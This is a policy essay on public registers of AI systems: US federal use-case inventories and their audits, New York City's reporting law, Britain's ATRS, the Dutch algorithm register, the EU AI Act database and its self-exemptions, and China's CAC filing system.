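In the first years, many agencies' inventories were missing, incomplete or inaccurate. In December 2022, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford reported in *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* that roughly half or more of the agencies they examined had not published an inventory. A year later, GAO reviewed the 1,241 uses that 20 agencies had reported and found that only five agencies had given complete information about every use. Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds* adds that 13 had left out required items, such as the stage a use had reached or the office responsible for it. GAO also found duplicates, and two inventories included entries that turned out not to be AI, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies have over 1,200 AI uses planned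 or in operation, watchdog finds* (2023). For 346 uses, the agencies had not established whether the AI was in operation or only planned.

The lists have improved since. In 2025 GAO checked the inventories of 11 agencies and judged them reliable enough for a general overview of how many uses there were and of what type. The number of agencies with entries in OMB's merged file rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, by Brookings' count. (OMB's figure of 56 presumably includes agencies that filed but had no individual uses to list.)

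The answers about risk are much less complete than the answers about existence. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. That figure includes cases where an agency listed a safeguard as "in process" although the AI was already running, so it doesn't mean that 85% had no safeguards. But the public has the most reason to want this information for high-impact uses. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the VA had described its protections for veterans in more detail in 2024 than in 2025. She thought the VA might still be taking the same care, but said she was much less confident that it was.

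Most of this auditing concerns entries that agencies had already filed. To measure how complete the inventories are, an auditor needs an independent record of which systems exist, as Phillips and colleagues had for drug trials. Brookings points to one probable gap, since the inventories do not account for AI brought into agencies by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team set up in 2025. Contracting records could serve as an independent check on AI that agencies buy, and they include one system that was missing from an inventory.

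### The Small Business Administration's missing entries

MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, published no inventory for 2021 through 2024. For the first three years, its officials believed they had nothing to list. In 2024 they compiled an internal inventory but did not publish it, which they blamed on poor documentation and staff turnover.

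Outsiders already had reason to doubt that the SBA had no AI. It had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud in its loan programmes and to screen applications for pandemic relief. In 2024 Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wrote to ask why it had not reported those uses, according to ExecutiveGov. The SBA posted a list of seven uses in March 2026, two months late, and officials described them as far from full implementation. In May, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended that the agency adopt policies to make sure it complied. That same month, the House Small Business Committee advanced a bill that would require the SBA to report on its AI every year.

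The new list soon proved incomplete. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a September report by the SBA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog. The report singled out a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans that was missing from the inventory. In January, the SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for what federal contracting documents called a fraud prevention pilot. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent.

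The SBA could perhaps defend the omission by arguing that it signed the contract after the December deadline for reporting to OMB, and that agencies are encouraged but not required to keep their public lists current during the year. But it did not post its list until March, and a use counts as soon as an agency starts acquiring the AI. A stricter rule on updates would have settled whether the omission was allowed.

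In this case the inventory revealed nothing about the fraud tools. Ernst knew about the earlier ones from the agency's own statements, and anyone could have found the Palantir contract in public records. But the duty to list the tools gave critics a clear standard. Without it, Ernst could have asked about the tools, but neither GAO nor the inspector general could have treated the missing list as a breach of the rules. The consequences were still mild. OMB's instructions set no penalty for filing late or not at all, and the SBA agreed to all of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to collect every AI use across the agency.

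### Entries that raised questions

Reporters have used the lists more directly. In early February 2026, before OMB had merged the agencies' inventories, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published an investigation based on the 29 that had been posted by then. The newspaper found 2,987 active uses, up from 1,684 a year earlier, and reported that the VA was developing a program to predict which veterans were likely to attempt suicide. FedScoop found entries for two tools at the health department's Administration for Children and Families that search for job descriptions and grants conflicting with Trump's orders against diversity programmes.

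Comparing entries can expose problems that no single entry would. Brookings noticed that two offices in the Justice Department had listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, but only one had labelled it high-impact. The name and label in each entry were enough to reveal this inconsistency. The tool has played a part in decisions about early release, and neither entry describes how the department manages the risks.

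### Relabelling high-impact uses

The disagreement over PATTERN comes partly from the definition of a high-impact use. Under Biden, a use needed extra safeguards if AI could "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Now it needs them if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. In the fraud example, a score that sends a claim to a human investigator influences the outcome, but an agency could argue that the investigator's findings are the principal basis for refusing the claim. That argument would not always succeed, because OMB's memo allows a use to be labeled high-impact even when a human oversees the decision.

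The share of uses with the riskier label fell from 16.5% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025, although the number rose from 351 to 445. Much of the fall in the share must come from NASA, which added over 400 entries, almost none of them high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name to see whether agencies had relabelled existing systems. Of the matched uses that had the riskier label in 2024, 175 (85%) kept an equivalent label in 2025 and 32 lost it. Eight other uses gained the label. Nine of the 32 downgraded uses were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and one of the 32 was machine learning that sorts threats for FBI field offices. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

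Most agencies did not use the new definition to remove their old labels. They still have a lot of discretion under its wording. In the 2025 inventory, 110 uses are labeled "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". Two branches of the Department of Homeland Security interpreted the definition differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement chose that label whenever the output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection marked such uses as high-impact and noted that the AI was not the sole basis. Friedler would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which she considers a much easier line to draw.

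Several agencies edited their inventories around the April 2026 deadline for safeguards, and some removed high-impact labels. They may have reviewed those uses more carefully and honestly concluded that the labels didn't apply, but an agency that wasn't ready for the deadline would also have had a reason to remove them then. The pressure to read the definition narrowly has continued. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the government's personnel office advised in August that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact. Screening applicants is one of the 15 kinds of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact.

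### Bundling and retiring entries

Collective reporting makes the total number of entries a poor guide to how much AI the government uses. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said that in 2025 more than three-quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. If those employees use it only to draft, summarise and write code, the agency can report all of that use with a few certificates and no individual entries. Yet GovExec found 102 individual entries that involved a version of Microsoft's Copilot. Brookings also found that some agencies listed ordinary statistical software such as R or Stata as AI uses, sometimes more than once, while others didn't list it.

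The rules for removing uses from the inventory can both raise and lower the total. When an agency drops a use that was on last year's list, it must report the use once more as retired, and may then delete it. This is useful to anyone who wants to know what failed, but it means that around 325 of the 3,611 entries for 2025 were for AI that agencies had already abandoned. A use counts as retired only if it was on the previous list, so a pilot that an agency starts in February and cancels in October may never appear. Agencies can also remove entries that no longer meet the criteria for inclusion without marking them as retired, so a use that an agency reclassifies as exempt research can disappear from the list.

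An overseer could follow most of these changes if every use had a permanent number. OMB requires an identifier in the inventories that agencies send it and forbids them to reuse a retired number, but it lets them delete the identifiers from the public version. The health, education and state departments were among those whose 2025 lists had no identifiers, so Brookings had to match uses by name and could not follow any that had been renamed. Agencies also keep editing their files after OMB has merged them. The Environmental Protection Agency first posted its list on 10 February, 13 days late, and its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) shows a spreadsheet dated 4 May, almost three weeks after OMB's release.

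## Public-sector registers in Britain, the Netherlands and New York City

Federal agencies had already begun to list their AI systems when auditors started finding gaps in the lists. New York City, by contrast, set up a task force in 2018 to advise it on automated decision systems but for almost a year would not name any of these systems to the members.

### New York's task force without a list

The idea came from James Vacca, a council member who could not answer constituents' questions about decisions that city software had helped to make. According to *Confronting Black Boxes*, a history from the AI Now Institute (Richardson, 2019), his bill as introduced in August 2017 would have made agencies publish the source code of systems that target services, impose penalties or guide policing. City officials objected that this would create a security risk and help people to game the systems.

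A draft from that autumn would have required much less. The mayor would have had to publish a list of all automated decision systems in use, with each system's purpose and the decisions it helped to make. The city could have released technical information later or explained why it was withholding it. The objections to publishing source code hardly apply to such a list. But in December 2017 the negotiators removed every disclosure requirement, including the list, and left only a task force to make recommendations.

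Mayor Bill de Blasio announced the task force's members in May 2018. Two of them, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and the Microsoft researcher Solon Barocas, complained to the City Council in April 2019. According to their testimony (*Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, 2019), members had repeatedly asked for examples and received none. The day before the hearing, the city suggested it might supply two but gave no date. The city had cited privacy and security concerns, which the two researchers said nobody could weigh in the abstract. They also reported that the task force had designed a form for developers to describe their systems, and that the city had made it drop the form at the start of 2019.

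At the same hearing, the task force's chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, said the city did not plan to produce a list for the members or the public. The chairs first wanted to settle what counts as an automated decision system. A week later, AI Now published a chart of known systems, compiled from press reports and public documents.

New York City's law covered any computerised algorithm used "to make or assist in making decisions". In its final report, which the city government published in November 2019, the task force noted that this definition might include a spreadsheet with a summing formula. Some members preferred to keep the definition broad so that it left out nothing important, while others thought this would make the recommendations unworkable, and they never agreed on an alternative. The task force recommended that agencies report their highest-priority systems first.

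Still, the dispute about spreadsheets was a poor reason not to name the obvious cases. The city's later lists show that its child-welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services, had been using a machine-learning model to rank abuse investigations since May 2018, the month de Blasio announced the task force. A deputy commissioner of the agency was a member of the task force.

### What the annual reporting law changed

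A week after the task force reported, council member Peter Koo introduced a bill for an annual list, which became Local Law 35. Each agency must report every automated decision system it used at least once in the previous year, according to Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025). Even a short pilot that can be missing from the federal inventory must therefore appear on New York's list. The law's exceptions include information whose disclosure would be illegal, endanger safety or interfere with an investigation, according to *New York City Council No. 1806-A*, a summary in the AI policy database AGORA.

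To avoid counting ordinary spreadsheets, New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation includes a tool only if it meets three tests. The tool must use machine learning, predictive analytics or something similar; it must make or help to make decisions about policies and how to carry them out; and those decisions must materially affect the public's rights, safety, benefits or other interests. The office's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools for 2025, compared with 31, 46 and 55 in the previous three years. Of the 58 agencies that took part in 2025, 19 reported at least one tool.

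The report lists the other 39 agencies by name, including the Department of Finance, the Department of Probation and the Housing Authority, each with a zero beside it. The zeros may all be correct. But if a reporter learned that the Housing Authority scores its tenants with an algorithm, she could now show that the agency had given a false answer, whereas in 2019 she could have shown only that nobody had mentioned the algorithm.

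It is harder to tell how much the list leaves out. At a council hearing in October 2024, transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology for Local Law 35* (2024), the official Alex Foard claimed 100% compliance by agencies in all four years of reporting. That presumably means that every agency sent in a return, which does not show that the returns listed every tool. The council member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked why the reports no longer gave both the number of tools agencies had identified and the number they had reported. Foard attributed this to the change from an earlier executive order to the new law. Without the number of identified tools, readers had nothing to compare the published total with.

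The entries have also become longer. After discussions at four meetings in Queens libraries, each with 10 to 30 people, the technology office asked agencies for more information about data and vendors, and added questions about how autonomous each tool is and how often staff use it. This list, too, has moved from disclosing that tools exist towards explaining how they work.

### Britain's recording standard

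Britain started with explanations of how individual tools work. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), published in November 2021, is a template that public bodies fill in for each tool, describing the tool, why they use it and how it works. The records are meant for publication on a central government website. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) gives examples, including software the energy department uses to issue fuel bill rebates to households that never applied, and a Camden Council tool that identifies tenants who are falling behind on their rent.

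The standard was voluntary until February 2024, when the government made it mandatory for central departments. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out the detailed rules that December. They cover ministerial and non-ministerial departments, and those agencies and other public bodies that deal with the public or provide front-line services. The Ministry of Defence is in the first phase, although the US Department of Defense doesn't have to file an inventory. Organisations outside the Freedom of Information Act are exempt.

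In Britain, a tool needs a record if it interacts directly with the public or has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect". Significant influence includes scoring or sorting cases before a human decides. A fraud score that only sends a claim to an investigator would probably count, although it might not be labelled high-impact in the US. No record is needed for civil servants' use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings, or for models that forecast demand for a service across the whole country. The requirement applies once a tool is in pilot or full use, so tools in earlier development can stay off the register. When a department retires a tool, it must mark the record as retired.

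To decide what to exempt, officials imagine that they have written a complete record and that someone has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. They publish whatever they would have released. Before withholding a detail, they are supposed to try a vaguer description, such as the type of data instead of the datasets' names. If they would have refused to confirm or deny that the tool exists, they publish nothing. The policy describes such cases as rare but does not call for departments to publish how many there are, so the public cannot check, and those tools remain deep secrets in Pozen's sense.

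The duty to publish records under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is government policy, not law. Departments seeking approval for certain high-risk digital spending must explain how they are meeting the duty, but the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) tells them that answering "no" will not lead to automatic rejection. Elena Hess-Rheingans, an official responsible for the rollout, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit their ATRS records".

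*Algo transparency reports issued by UK government departments* (MLex, 2024) noted that a batch of records from 14 bodies came out on 17 December 2024, ten months after the announcement. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records on the website in January 2025. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. The post also reports that the government kept its promise to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025.

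That is a respectable result, but the departments drew up the list of identified tools themselves. The promise did not cover tools that a department overlooked in March 2025 or adopted in April. It also left out the public bodies attached to departments, which run many of the services that people use.

### What outsiders found

Public Law Project, a legal charity, had been compiling its own list, the Tracking Automated Government register. It counted more than fifty automated tools in *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI*, a paper written soon after the February 2024 announcement. That was more than the government's own website would show almost a year later, even though the charity had no power to compel disclosure.

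The two totals measure different things, so calculating coverage from them is risky. The charity counts any public authority, including police forces and councils, and it includes preliminary decisions, such as delaying a couple's wedding while officials investigate whether the marriage is a sham. The official register has since become much larger than the charity's, but it still contains little about some of the most sensitive uses. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology stated in its *Response* to an information request that police forces had submitted only two records, one from Hampshire and Thames Valley and one from West Midlands. The standard is not mandatory for the police.

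According to Public Law Project, researchers uncovered most of the known uses, much of the time through information requests. This work is laborious, and the charity believes its register covers only a small part of what exists. Requesters also need some hint of what to ask for. They might ask a department for every impact assessment it has written on automated decisions, or start from a tool that a minister has mentioned in a speech. In March 2019, New York's city comptroller was able to send the task force questions about eight types of system only because he already knew roughly what agencies were using.

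Procurement records can reveal that a system exists, because a contract notice usually names the supplier and what it is supplying. They exposed the Small Business Administration's anti-fraud pilot in Washington. They are much less useful for software that an agency writes itself. At least five of the six tools that New York's child-welfare agency listed for 2025 have no vendor, so a search of the city's contracts would probably have missed them. Outsiders depend on leaks, lucky records requests or a requirement that agencies list their tools to find out about such software.

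### The Dutch scandal and the national register

The Dutch register followed a scandal over childcare benefits. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm to help decide which claims to examine, and the algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) reports that wrongly accused families suffered bankruptcies and lasting damage to their mental health, and that thousands of children were taken into foster care. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Parliament pressed for a public list of the algorithms that the government uses, and a national register opened in December 2022.

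Registration was not compulsory in the Netherlands, and few organisations registered their AI in the first two years. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the government's spending and performance, asked 70 central government organisations what AI they had. They reported 433 systems, of which only 5%, or about 20, were in the register.

The auditors made their own list and compared the register with it, a check that the federal inventory mostly lacks. Their list has weaknesses too. The organisations answered for themselves and, like everyone else, had trouble deciding what counts as AI. Some of the 433 systems were also experiments, which may matter less to the public than systems in daily use. But these errors would have to be enormous for the register's coverage, measured at 5%, to be good. The result also shows that readers can infer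 little from an organisation's absence from a voluntary register, because at that time nearly every organisation with AI was leaving most of it out.

### Whether a listed tool can be challenged

Critics doubt that even a complete register would do much for the people the tools affect. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened city registers in 2020, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised them as a model. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that such registers risk becoming "ethics theater". They argued that when a city selects a few systems and describes them in calm administrative language, it makes automated welfare look normal and draws attention away from the political question of whether to use the systems at all. On this argument, a register can reassure residents without giving people who are wrongly flagged a way to correct the error.

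The benefits scandal gives the critics some support. Busuioc and colleagues recount that victims who tried to challenge the system learned that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs, and that some officials reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so". By then the families knew that an algorithm existed. They lacked an explanation and an official with the information and authority to reverse the decision, and a register entry would have provided neither.

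Busuioc and colleagues nevertheless defend disclosure, though against other critics. They regard it as a necessary but insufficient first step. Somebody must then use the information to question the authority, and be able to impose consequences. If nobody does, they blame the institutions that should have followed up, not the disclosure. This seems right as far as it goes, but it is a little too convenient, because it means no failure could ever count against a register. A register is part of the problem if a government sets it up instead of a complaints procedure.

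New York's child-welfare model is a good test of both arguments. The agency's entry in the 2025 list describes how it works. On the tenth day of an investigation, the model estimates each child's likelihood of being involved in a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The highest score among the children becomes the score for the case. A quality assurance unit can review only about 3,000 of the agency's roughly 50,000 investigations a year, so it reviews those with the highest scores. If the reviewers find gaps in the work, they follow up with the field office. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the score, and the agency states that it does not use the model to support any other decision about a family.

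The entry discloses far more than the tool's existence, but a parent under investigation could still do very little with it. She cannot learn from it whether the model selected her case for review, or how to object if it did. The entry may also omit the inputs she would most want to dispute. Route Fifty reported that the agency had come under scrutiny for a tool, apparently this one, whose variables include neighbourhood and family size, which are correlated with a family's wealth. In the entry, the agency describes the inputs only as its own administrative data on past and present involvement with child welfare, such as investigations and time in foster care. That description may be accurate, since such files could well record where a family lives, but a reader would not guess from it that the inputs might include neighbourhood.

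So Cath and Jansen's criticism holds for the individual parent. The reply is stronger for people with some power to follow up, although there is little evidence for it. Privacy advocates and reporters scrutinised the model, but nothing shows that the city's list led them to it. In November 2025 the City Council unanimously passed three bills known together as the GUARD Act, and all three became law, according to intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025*. The main one creates an office of algorithmic accountability. According to the bill summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199*, the office must assess the risks of tools before agencies deploy them, take complaints from the public and carry out corrective action. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the council that the bills did not specify what the standards for using AI should be or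 how to audit against them.

Another of the three laws requires the office to publish the name of every AI system it has assessed before deployment, according to New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025). Anyone could compare this list with the annual list of tools in use and see which ones the office had not assessed. As with registered trials, a failure to publish results would also be more informative, because readers would know that an assessment had taken place.

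Britain has no equivalent office. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them, and that gaps between regulators will leave some of those it harms without redress. By then the ATRS had been mandatory for departments for two and a half years. A register does not help people who never think to look at it, and Public Law Project has proposed that public authorities tell people about an automated tool in the decision letter, with an explanation, and link to the register wherever people encounter such tools. Such a duty would reach most benefit claimants. It might still miss the parent in New York, because the model's only output is a place in a queue for internal review, which gives the agency no obvious occasion to write to her.

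## Registering systems with a regulator in the European Union and China

The American, British and Dutch lists cover AI that public bodies use. The EU and China also require companies to register certain systems with a regulator, even if no government uses them.

### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and deciding who receives public benefits. Under Article 49, the provider of a high-risk system for one of these uses must register itself and the system in an EU database before selling the system or putting it into service. Article 71 makes the European Commission responsible for running the database.

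*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, shows that a provider can be a public authority or a company, and that putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. An agency that writes its own software, as New York's child-welfare agency seems to, would therefore have to register it, even though no contract would reveal that the software exists.

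A public authority that uses a high-risk system must add its own entry, which links to the provider's entry and summarises the authority's assessments of the system's effects on fundamental rights and data protection. The authority must not use the system if it finds that the provider has not registered it. A company that wants to sell to governments therefore has a commercial reason to register.

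Private users do not have to register. If 40 banks use the same credit-scoring product, the database will contain one entry for it, and a customer can't tell from that entry whether her bank uses the product. The bank has to inform her separately.

Anyone can read most of the database. The public entry for a high-risk system includes the provider's name, the system's name and purpose, a concise description of its data and operating logic, and the instructions for use. Like the US inventory, the entry discloses much more than the system's existence.

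The EU database does not include all high-risk AI. Providers register systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, at national level instead. AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, has no entry. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a part of the database that only the Commission and certain national supervisors can read. Each entry identifies the provider and the system, and gives the system's purpose, its status and the countries where it is available. It leaves out the operating logic and the instructions for use, so it discloses, in confidence, little more than that the system exists. That may be enough for a supervisor willing to ask questions, like the Justice Department lawyers in Pozen's example.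 But the public cannot tell how many systems this part of the database holds, because the Act does not require the Commission to publish the number.

### When the duty starts

The database will probably stay fairly empty for a while. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk AI. The duty to register is in Article 49, which is in Section 5, so on a literal reading it began in August 2026. But the article that determines which systems are high-risk is in Section 1, and until that article applies, a provider can reasonably argue that it has nothing to register.

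Older systems will leave a longer-lasting gap in the database. A high-risk system that was on the market before the rules start will fall under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. But a hiring tool that a company launches in November 2027 and never redesigns could stay off the database permanently, so a count of Europe's high-risk systems based on the database will be too low.

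### Providers that exempt themselves

Suppose a supplier wants to sell its fraud-scoring tool to benefits agencies in Spain and Portugal. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for benefits, or to withdraw those benefits, so the tool is probably on the list. The supplier may still conclude that it is not high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of these conditions:

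- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The supplier chooses the last condition, because an investigator looks into every claim that the tool flags. The law firm Taylor Wessing gives a similar example in which a person steps in after the system's preparatory tasks. However, the exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people, which roughly means using personal data to evaluate things like their behaviour or financial situation. A tool that predicts which claimants are cheating almost certainly does this. The supplier might reply that its tool only checks documents for signs of forgery and does not evaluate the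 claimant.

The supplier decides this question itself, at least at first. It must write down its assessment before selling the tool and give the assessment to a national authority on request. Under the original Act, it also had to register the tool in the public database. The Omnibus kept that duty but removed two of the fields that Annex VIII requires in each entry.

| Information in the public entry | High-risk system | Exempted system, original Act | Exempted system, after the Omnibus |
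|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, system name and purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether it is on the market, in service or withdrawn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data used and operating logic, in brief | Yes | No | No |
| Which exemption condition the provider relies on | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |
| Short summary of why the exemption applies | Not applicable | Yes | No |
| EU countries where it is available | Yes | Yes | No |

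In November 2025 the Commission proposed deleting the duty to register exempted systems. It argued that this would reduce the burden on companies, which would still have to document their assessments. In January 2026 the board of national data protection authorities (EDPB) and the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions (EDPS) objected in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They argued that a database entry lets buyers check a system before using it and alerts authorities that they may need to ask for the assessment. They also warned that removing the duty would give providers an incentive to claim the exemption too readily. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both restored the duty.

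The data protection authorities had the better argument. A right to request an assessment is of little use to an authority that doesn't know the system exists. Kwon and Casper found the same circular problem in the American bill on frontier models. The savings would also have been small. The Commission estimated, in figures cited by the joint opinion, that at most 1,485 companies would each have saved €100, or €148,500 a year in total. That estimate also suggests that the list of exempted systems will be short enough for officials to read.

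The shorter entry still gives an authority a reason to act. An official who reads that a tool scores benefit claims for fraud, and that its provider relies on the exemption for preparatory work, should immediately wonder whether the tool profiles people. She can then request the full assessment. Once she has established that a system is high-risk, her powers can extend to the data sets and even the source code, as *Transparency towards Stakeholders* explains.

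Removing the summary of reasons will make it harder to decide which providers to question first. Removing the list of countries seems harder to justify, because the list contained almost no sensitive information and a Portuguese authority could have used it to see which exempted systems were available in Portugal. Now the authority may have to ask each provider. The entries for exempted police and border systems are even shorter, because they also omit which condition the provider relies on.

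A provider that denies its system is on the Annex III list does not register it and need not write the assessment that Article 6 requires for exempted systems. If authorities start to question every exemption, some companies may prefer to make this argument instead. Clearer definitions would help, and the law firm Paul Weiss notes that the Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

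### The notification duty that Europe abandoned

The EU has tried a much broader register before. The 1995 Data Protection Directive generally required organisations to notify their national data protection authority before beginning any automated processing of personal data. The notice gave the organisation's name, the purpose of the processing, the kinds of people and data involved, the recipients of the data, planned transfers outside the EU, and the security measures. Each authority kept a register of the notices that anyone could inspect, with the security details left out. This was close to what the HEW committee had proposed in 1973, except that member states could exempt low-risk processing and organisations that appointed an internal data protection officer.

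In 2018, the GDPR abolished the general duty to notify regulators of personal data processing. Its Recital 89 says that notification imposed administrative and financial burdens but "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". It calls for replacing "indiscriminate" notification with procedures that focus on processing likely to create a high risk. Most organisations now keep an internal record of their processing and show it to the authority on request, so the public no longer has a register it can read without asking. Organisations must assess high-risk processing in advance and consult the authority if they cannot reduce the risk enough.

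Recital 89 of the GDPR is probably the best argument against registering exempted AI systems, because registering a system that really poses no significant risk looks like the kind of paperwork the GDPR was meant to end. But that objection applies to indiscriminate notification, and the AI Act's duty is much narrower. It covers only systems in areas that legislators have already identified as sensitive, where the provider has a financial interest in concluding that its product is harmless. When the Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, it estimated that notification cost businesses about €130 million a year, nearly 900 times what it later hoped to save by dropping the registration of exempted AI.

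The old duty is still a warning that registrations need follow-up. The AI Act suggests that authorities use the database when checking self-exemptions, but it sets no required number of checks.

### Filing algorithms in China

China's system began with recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in a feed. Under rules in force since March 2022, companies must file certain algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. The requirement applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", as translated in ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. This is a test of political influence, and it is much vaguer than a compute threshold.

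Later rules covered generative AI. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a legal overview by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), explains that rules from January 2023 cover synthetic text, speech, images and similar content, and apply both to companies that supply the technology and to those that offer the service. Measures that took effect in August 2023 added requirements for generative AI services offered to the public, and large models now go through a separate, more demanding filing. ChinaTalk found that its sources on the procedures sometimes contradicted each other, and that the procedures were poorly formalised and constantly changing.

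In China, the public sees very little of what a company submits. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), which compares China and Britain, the published details are the algorithm's name, category and main purpose, the company, the application that uses the algorithm, and a filing number. The company also gives the regulator technical details and a security self-assessment written on the regulator's template. For a large model, it must add its service agreement, the rules its staff follow when labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and the questions it uses to test the model.

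The same filing gives the public notice that a system exists and gives the regulator a long explanation of how it works. The keyword lists show that part of the purpose is to control the models' output. The comparison found that the required safeguards for generative AI emphasise national security, misinformation and harmful output, while those for recommendation systems focus more on bias, manipulation and users' autonomy. A government can therefore run an informative public list for reasons largely unrelated to accountability.

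In practice, a filing in China can work more like a licence than a notice. On 15 July 2026 the CAC released a list of seven generative AI services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence (Sina, *国家网信办发布端侧生成式人工智能服务备案公告*, 2026). *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) treated the entry as permission to launch, and added that Apple would reportedly work with the Chinese companies Baidu and Alibaba.

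An application that is already online must display the name and number of the filed or registered model it uses, either prominently or on its product page, so users can identify the model without searching the lists. This is similar to Public Law Project's proposal that British authorities mention automated tools in decision letters. It also makes some breaches visible, because anyone can notice when a popular chatbot displays no number.

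### Counting China's generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) counts two kinds of entry. A company that offers a generative AI service generally completes a national filing. An application that calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a registration with the CAC's local branch. The latest totals come from the CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier totals come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), with the 2024 figures calculated from its totals and yearly additions.

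| Cumulative total | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 31 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services with a national filing | 302 | 748 | 1,245 |
| Applications registered locally | 105 | 435 | 955 |

Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* reports a much larger total of 3,739 generative AI tools from about 2,353 companies as of April 2025, when the CAC's list of nationally filed services held only a few hundred. That figure comes from a spreadsheet that the consultancy Trivium China compiled from algorithm filings, which are separate from the filings for generative AI services. One company may file several algorithms, and suppliers of the underlying technology file too. Neither this figure nor the total of 1,245 generative AI services is wrong, but they count different units and are easily confused.

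The totals may also include services that have since closed. A company that ends a recommendation service has 20 working days to cancel its filing, but the CAC announces the number of generative AI services that have ever completed a filing.

### What researchers have learned from the lists

Foreign researchers have found China's lists useful. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) used the registry's user manual to study how the government was approaching algorithms, months before the government had rules specifically for generative AI. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* used the consultancy's spreadsheet to examine how fast the industry was growing, where the tools were being built and which companies were building most of them. Its author said a similar list for the US would be valuable. The register was growing by 250 to 300 entries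 a month in early 2025, according to Gradient Flow.

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* used two of the lists to challenge the idea that China is running a single, centrally directed AI race. It found that private companies lead development, that frontier developers are pursuing specialised models, and that activity is concentrated in certain places because local governments compete to attract it. In January 2026, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* confirmed the regional concentration, putting the city's share of filed models at 30%.

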